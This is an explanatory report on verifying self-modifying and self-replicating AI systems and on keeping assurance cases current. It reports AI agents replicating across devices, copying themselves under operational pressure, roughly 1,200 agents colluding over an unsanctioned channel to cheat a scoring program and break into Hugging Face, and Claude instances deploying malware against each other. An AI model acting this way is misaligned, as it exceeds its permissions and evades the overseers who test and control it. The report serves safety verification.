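A larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the sequence on all eight test machines in four of five runs, according to the Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026). The researchers had removed the break-in step. With only five runs, the true success rate could be as low as 28%. The Czech account *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (volny.centrum.cz, 2026) adds that the devices were emulated and required no authentication. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports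 that no other open model in the tests completed the full sequence.

The most interesting result for a verifier comes from a nine-billion-parameter model whose copies each passed on notes about what had worked and what had failed. The success rate for setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% in later generations. In von Neumann's terms, the notes became part of the description. If each copy made two attempts and all the other steps succeeded, the notes would raise *m* from 0.9 to between 1.2 and 1.7. A lineage that would have died out could then keep growing, with no change to the model's weights.

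The copies would also be slow. Setting up the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours, according to volny.centrum.cz. Anthropic estimated that a network as large as Kimwolf, a botnet of hijacked Android devices, could hold about 133,000 copies, which together would have the computing power of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 processors.

Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Anthropic's post had "more than [a] hint of vendor exaggeration", while the computer scientist Zhengxiong Li was more concerned because there might be no single place to shut such a program down. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible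 to shut down* (2026) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks the possibility is worth considering but warns against treating it as a prediction. Anthropic has not publicly demonstrated a model spreading by itself among real consumer devices.

### Copying as a side effect of ordinary work

An agent may also make too many copies because more copies help with its task. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents the job of keeping a service running as demand changed. According to Air and colleagues' summary of the paper, more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. At least one model stopped replicating completely when the instructions prohibited using the cluster's resources. Making models reason before acting generally reduced uncontrolled copying, though reasoning can also make a model more confident in a bad decision.

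*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harder version of the task, in which an automated process regularly shuts down parts of the service to free resources. This test is useful because the arithmetic above doesn't hold for an agent that replaces every copy it loses. Removing copies faster normally lowers *m*, but here each removal causes the agent to make another copy.

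### What copies do together

Suppose every copy of the shop's agent checks that a refund is no larger than the customer's payment. A customer sends the same request twice, and two copies handle it at the same time. Each finds no earlier refund on record and refunds the full payment. Each refund passes the check, but together they come to twice what the customer paid. The requirement has to limit the total refunded by all the copies, and the test has to run several copies at once on shared records.

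Communication between agents can also spread behaviour that is rare in any one of them. Suppose an agent working alone finds a way to cheat in one run out of 1,000. A tester who watches 300 runs will probably see no cheating. Among 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way to cheat. If the agents can exchange messages, the others can then use it too.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned shared channel. They developed a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it. The incident is not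 an example of self-reproduction, because OpenAI had started these agents, but no test of one isolated agent could have revealed their cooperation.

At least one agent refused to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. A verifier who interviewed only that agent would have had a much too favourable picture of the group. In the same source, a reader criticised the restrictive terms on which OpenAI had given the investigators access.

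Copies can also work against one another. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three instances of the same Claude model competing goals for rewriting a shared program. The agents used self-replicating malware against each other. The conflict came from combining the tasks, so testing each agent alone would not have produced it.

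### Why no program can detect every virus

A test that could detect self-copying in any program would help with verification, but no such test can always be correct for computer viruses, which copy themselves into other programs. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved this in the 1980s.

Suppose a perfect virus detector exists, and somebody writes a program that runs it on the program's own code. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program does nothing, and if the detector classifies it as harmless, the program copies itself into other programs. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist. This argument is closely related to Rice's theorem. As with self-modification, the solution is to accept some false alarms or restrict what programs can do.

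Detectors can still recognise known viruses and catch many new ones. But a verifier who needs a guarantee should check that the agent's permissions prevent it from starting programs on other machines, whatever code it runs. The verifier can do this without predicting what the agent will do.

### Limiting and tracking copies

A simple *copy limit* gives each unit a counter. Starting from one unit, even a limit of three copies per unit and five generations allows 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 units. Each copy inherits the counter, so a copying error can remove it. That lineage can then grow without limit and may soon outnumber the others.

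A separate server that issues a fixed number of permits is safer, because the total stays the same whatever happens inside the copies. The server has to check that a permit is left and deduct it in one step. Otherwise, two copies could both claim the last permit. A similar gap between checking and writing caused the AWS outage. The cluster must also block any copy that lacks a permit. An instruction not to use more resources is much weaker, because it relies on the agent to obey.

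If copies depend on a resource that someone controls, that person can stop them without knowing where they all are. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents that consist of a few text files and use a language model run by someone else. These agents are far easier to copy than a model's weights, but they rely more on outside services, so the company that runs the model could cut them off. This safeguard fails if an agent can switch to another provider or to an open model. Cutting off a provider also would not have stopped most of the successful copies in Palisade's tests, which had everything they needed on their own machines. To test the safeguard, a verifier should cut off the resource and confirm that every copy stops, including copies that have had time to look for a substitute.

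*Integrity checks* compare each copy with the approved original. A program can do this by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files that will almost certainly differ if the files do. Suppose each copying has a 0.001 chance of introducing an error, and the whole checking process misses one error in 1,000. Then only one copying in a million produces an undetected error, and the chance that a lineage has none after 1,000 generations rises from 37% without checks to 99.9% with them. Something outside the copy has to do the check, because a faulty copy might skip it.

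Hashes work less well for AI agents, because two agents with identical weights can have different notes, settings and tools. In Palisade's tests, copies used different file locations, start-up programs and settings. Some agents downloaded the public version of the weights instead of copying the ones they were running on. Such a copy would lack any extra safety training the original had received, but would still pass a check against the public version. An exact copy will also have all the original's faults, so an integrity check can't replace testing.

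Finally, an *inventory* should record each copy's location, parent, version and owner. Without one, nobody can be sure that a repair or recall has reached every copy. The verifier should compare the inventory with a search of the network, preferably two searches that use different methods. If one search finds 80 copies, the other finds 60, and 48 appear in both, the estimated total is

80 × 60/48 = 100.

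Together, the searches found 92 different copies, so they probably missed about eight. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every copy is equally easy to find. If some copies are hard to find by either method, the true total is higher. If the operators removed the 92 and the other eight each made 1.1 more copies on average, there would be about a 79% chance that the population would start growing again.

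## Building and judging the assurance case

The operator of the shop's refund agents may have a permit server, an inventory of copies, 300 clean test runs and a proof that no refund exceeds the customer's payment. Somebody still has to explain why these safeguards and results show that the shop can use the agents safely, and what they don't cover. An assurance case sets out that explanation so that another person can check it.

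### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts with a claim about a particular system, such as "the pump's night-time dosing is acceptably safe". The context states which patients, sensor and software version the claim covers. Few people could judge such a broad claim directly, so engineers keep splitting it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a proof, a test or a record to support it. They often draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has standard symbols for claims, context, evidence and assumptions.

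*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* gives a small example of an assurance case for a heating system's software. The top claim is that the software is always safe. Simulation supports a sub-claim about the part that controls the heating, and testing supports one about the part that monitors it. A formal proof supports another sub-claim, that the two parts are independent. This sub-claim is easy to omit, but it matters because a single fault could disable both parts if they were not independent, even if each had passed its own checks.

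The sub-claims usually come from a list of ways the system could do harm. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. The hazards included flying too close to a surface, hitting mine equipment and, at worst, causing a fire or an explosion. The engineers therefore needed evidence that the drone could retrace its path and land safely after a failure.

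A reason to disbelieve part of a case is a *defeater*. For example, the sub-claim that fewer than 1% of the pump's 60-night histories include a failure rests on 300 failure-free histories with simulated patients. A reviewer might learn that four of the first 50 real patients had a failure within 60 nights, which is direct evidence against the claim. The program that counted failures might have skipped nights with missing readings, which would make the evidence unreliable. Or the simulated patients might never take steroids, in which case the evidence is accurate but doesn't establish the claim, which may still be false. Doubts of this last kind are the hardest to spot, so a good case lists the ones its writers thought of, with an answer to each or an admission that they have none.

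### A short case for an adaptive pump

Suppose the top claim is that the pump's night-time dosing is acceptably safe for adults at home. Part of the case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate is between 0.6 and 1.2 units an hour | Proof about the program that limits the rate | Another program can also write to the schedule | Somebody changes the limiting program or what connects to it |
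| The current rate keeps this patient's glucose in range | Forecast from the patient's recent log | The sensor has drifted | The pump adopts a new rate, or the patient's needs change |
| The pump reconsiders a raised rate within two nights of normal readings | Model checking of the planning rule | The model leaves out missing readings | The pump gets a new planning rule |
| Fewer than 1% of 60-night histories include a failure | 300 clean histories with simulated patients | Real patients take medicines that the simulation omits | The pump gets a new planning rule, or a new group of patients starts using it |
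| The doctor's limits suit this patient | The doctor's last review | The patient has started taking steroids | The patient's health or treatment changes |

The proof about the limits holds however often the rate changes, but the forecast is valid only until the next change. The doctor's review can expire even if the pump has not changed.

If the pump adapts every three nights, it needs about 120 new forecasts a year. A manufacturer with 10,000 pumps in use would have about 1.2 million versions of the case a year, far too many for anyone to read. The reviewer therefore has to judge the procedure that produces them.

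### ENTRUST: completing the case at run time

ENTRUST, the method in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, starts from a reusable argument with blanks. Engineers fill in some before deployment, and the running system fills in the rest each time it changes its configuration, using the results of its run-time checks.

The top claim is that the system meets its requirements at all times. One branch of the argument concerns the present configuration, and another concerns the controller's ability to find and apply a new one when conditions change. The researchers tried the method on the underwater vehicle described earlier and on a system that trades currencies through six online services, with two providers to choose from for each:

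| | Underwater vehicle | Currency-trading system |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from before deployment | Tests of the software that runs the controller; model checking of the controller, including its fallback | The same kinds of evidence |
| Fallback if the controller finds no acceptable configuration within 2 seconds | Stop | Place no order |
| Evidence that the running system adds | At least 20 accurate measurements and at most 120 joules per 10 metres, at the lowest cost | At least a 90% chance of completing each run and at most 5 seconds of response time, at the lowest cost |
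| Configurations to compare | 147 | 64 |

In one trading scenario, the reliability of the exchange-rate service fell from 97.6% to 90%, so the system switched to a more reliable provider. That left some reliability to spare, so it also moved to a faster but slightly less reliable provider of economic analysis. It then completed a new version of the assurance case with the calculations for the new configuration.

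The researchers confirmed that the controller made the right choice in each scenario. Before deployment, model checking took less than 12 minutes for each general property of the controller, such as freedom from deadlock. In operation, the trading system rechecked its configurations in under 2 seconds, at up to 30 milliseconds each. But with three providers for each service, there would be 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 configurations, which could take 22 seconds at the same speed. The system would then often reach its 2-second limit and place no order, which is safe but would make the system of little use to a trader.

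ENTRUST keeps old versions of the assurance case so that auditors can examine them after an accident. People can also use a new version to decide whether to approve a major change before the system makes it.

The results are good evidence that software can keep a structured argument up to date, but weaker evidence that the argument is right. The researchers simulated the changes, judged the resulting cases themselves, and had not yet presented any to a regulator. They also assumed that the controlled system worked correctly and that someone else had established that its requirements were right.

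### Perpetual assurances

Some of the same researchers have a broader aim in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that people and the system should keep producing evidence together for as long as the system is in service.

They set ten requirements for this process. It must observe sources of uncertainty, measure them, handle several at once, derive new evidence, add it to the argument, and combine it with evidence from human experts where necessary. It also needs evidence about its own tools and human activities. For example, engineers would have to certify a model checker for use inside a running system. The updates must be timely, must not disturb normal operation, and must be in a form that people can audit.

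The process must finish updating the argument before the system does anything the old version did not cover. ENTRUST falls slightly short of this, because the underwater vehicle can take up to 2 seconds to change configuration or stop after a sensor deteriorates.

Weyns and colleagues suggest that, for some systems, engineers could reduce the checking done at run time by verifying a whole envelope of behaviour before release. The running system then checks only that its next change stays inside that envelope. This would suit the pump's 13 permitted rates, for any requirement that does not depend on the patient's current condition.

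### When the update repeats a mistake

An automatically updated case may repeat its designers' false assumptions. If they never considered steroids, the pump will still produce a new forecast every three nights and the case will always have a recent date, but every forecast will leave out steroids. The updates only fill in blanks that the designers provided, so they don't add a branch to the argument for a hazard that nobody thought of.

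Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the pump's model of the patient omits something important. If the model is sound, the dosing claim is true with probability 99.9%, and if it isn't, with probability 50%. Overall, the claim is true with probability

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 97.4%.

Perfect run-time checks would raise this only to 97.5%. A thousand more updates from the same model would not raise it, because the 5% doubt is about the model itself.

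Evidence from outside the model can reduce that doubt. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it and checked them using proofs, simulation, run-time monitors and a physical test bed. The physical tests exposed hardware limitations that affected requirements which had looked satisfactory in simulation. An assurance case that updated itself from the simulation alone would have missed these limitations.

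A supporter of perpetual assurances could reply that a fixed document also contains its writers' mistakes and goes out of date. This seems right, and continual monitoring may reveal a false assumption when forecasts start to fail. But Weyns and colleagues' own classification includes uncertainty that nobody is aware of, which a system can hardly monitor on purpose. Automatic updates are therefore best for numbers that change often. People should review the structure of the argument on a fixed schedule and after every surprise, using some measurements that the system did not produce.

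### What aviation allows to change

Certification normally requires developers to connect every software function to a documented requirement and a test, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. This is difficult for a neural network, even one that never changes, because nobody can trace its individual weights to requirements.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (FAA, 2024) distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. The manufacturer of a learned system may collect data in service and train a better version, but each new version needs safety assurance before release. For a learning system, nobody can approve each version, so the assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic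 and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

The main industry standard will be narrower still. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing the standard, limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not adapt afterwards. It also excludes software above assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. Level C is for software whose failure would be major but not hazardous or catastrophic, so the standard could not support a neural network whose failure might crash an airliner.

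In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments on the draft standard and hoped to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft in late October 2026, with a new publication target of 31 December. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

Europe's regulator, EASA, has not finished its rules either. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and had not responded to public comments as of September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June 2026, EASA extended its concept paper, an earlier stage of guidance, to reinforcement learning and advanced automation. A manufacturer can train a model by reinforcement learning and then freeze it, so the extension does not necessarily cover learning in flight.

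So a manufacturer who wants to certify a network that learns in service still has no agreed method to follow.

### Approving changes in advance

Tavčar and colleagues describe the conventional validation of medical equipment as three checks: that people have installed it correctly, that each function works within its stated range, and that the whole device performs reproducibly. If a device updates itself, the last two checks may no longer hold. Medical regulators in the United States can approve some changes to a device before they happen.

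Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a medical device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks that plans for devices that use AI include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan can cover changes that people make or changes that software makes automatically.

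A plan for the pump might allow new versions of the planning rule if each passed tests on 300 fresh histories and kept the same dose limits. The plan could not extend a pump authorised for adults to children, because changes generally have to stay within the device's intended use.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Once the rules for these systems apply, a provider will have to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The provider will also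 have to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence what the system learns later.

The FDA reviews the plan, whereas many providers under the AI Act will carry out the conformity assessment themselves. In those cases, perhaps nobody outside the company will have checked whether its list of permitted changes is sensible.

| Rules | What may change without new approval | What needs new approval or assessment |
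|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Nothing in the learned model | Every new version of the model |
| Draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE | Nothing in the model while it is in service | New versions; the draft does not cover models that learn in service |
| FDA change control plan | Changes in the authorised plan that pass its tests | Significant changes outside the plan, including a new intended use |
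| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes that the provider determined in advance, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or the intended purpose |

### Whether to freeze the system

Freezing a system keeps evidence about it valid for longer and lets that evidence accumulate. If 1,000 pumps run the same fixed software for 60 nights, they provide 1,000 histories of one design, whereas pumps that each learn their own planning rule provide only one history per design. Fixed software also makes a failure easier for investigators to reproduce, and a single repair will suit every pump.

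But a frozen system can become unsafe or useless when its surroundings change. In the ENTRUST experiments, the underwater vehicle's starting configuration would have taken too few accurate measurements during the sensor failures. Running all three sensors all the time would have taken enough but exceeded the energy limit. Freezing a system also delays repairs, because a known fault stays in service until somebody approves the new version.

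For most safety-critical systems, the best compromise seems to be freezing the adaptation rule and letting the settings vary within verified limits. A change control plan can then cover new rules that the manufacturer develops and tests outside the device. Unrestricted learning in service is more suitable where mistakes do little harm. The FAA recommends starting with lower-risk uses, such as small drones and experimental aircraft, and using the experience to develop methods for airliners.

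### Safety cases for frontier AI

The assurance case for a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, can go out of date even if the model's weights don't change. Users may discover new ways around its safeguards, or a developer may connect it to more powerful tools.

In a 2025 example of a safety case against misuse, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to deal with the first problem. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and a risk model converts this into an estimate of how much the safeguards deter misuse. The developer repeats the estimate after release. If evasion took 40 hours of expert work at approval and a newly published trick reduces it to two, the developer can recalculate the risk and respond without waiting for an incident.

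Also in 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a case that an agent working inside an AI company would not leak sensitive data. Testers build versions of the agent that try to leak the data, and measure how well monitoring and other controls stop them. One of the main claims is that the controls work at least as well in use as in the tests. That claim would need to be checked again if a new tool were added or the monitor changed.

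A December 2024 proposal by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues borrows an idea from driverless cars by linking claims to *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the software flags the claim, and people decide how to revise the case. The certificates that Sengupta proposed in 2026 for self-evolving agents could supply similar evidence, since each one records the statistical test that a change passed.

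These proposals improve on a document that nobody reopens after release. They also share ENTRUST's weakness, because developers choose the indicators and a model that recognises tests could keep a test-based indicator low. Clymer's and Korbak's examples concern hypothetical developers, so they do not show how well such a case would hold up over a year of real changes.

### Questions for a reviewer

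A reviewer can learn a lot by choosing a change that the designers did not expect and asking them to show which parts of the case it would affect. The following questions call for evidence that the reviewer can inspect:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim, and where does it apply? | A written claim that names the version, users, surroundings and permitted configurations |
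| What can change in service? | A full list of settings, stored data, code and weights, with replays showing that nothing else affects the output |
| Which evidence does each change invalidate? | A map from parts of the system to claims, and a trial change that flags the right ones |
| Do the tests apply to the version in use? | The version and stored state for every test run |
| Are there enough independent runs? | A test plan that predates the results, and a record of every run, including failures |
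| Could the system have recognised the tests? | A comparison of its behaviour in tests and in monitored use |
| What happens if no configuration passes, or time runs out? | Tests that force the system into its fallback from dangerous states as well as normal ones |
| Can the system alter its limits, its monitor or the case itself? | Its permissions, and the results of attempts to make those changes from inside |
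| How far has it drifted since the first approval? | A comparison with the version that people originally approved, as well as with the previous one |
| How many copies exist, and do they match? | An inventory, integrity checks and an independent search of the network |
| Which assumption would do the most harm if it were false? | A measurement of that assumption that does not come from the system or its model |
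| Can people undo a bad change in time? | A timed rehearsal that restores the old version together with its stored state |
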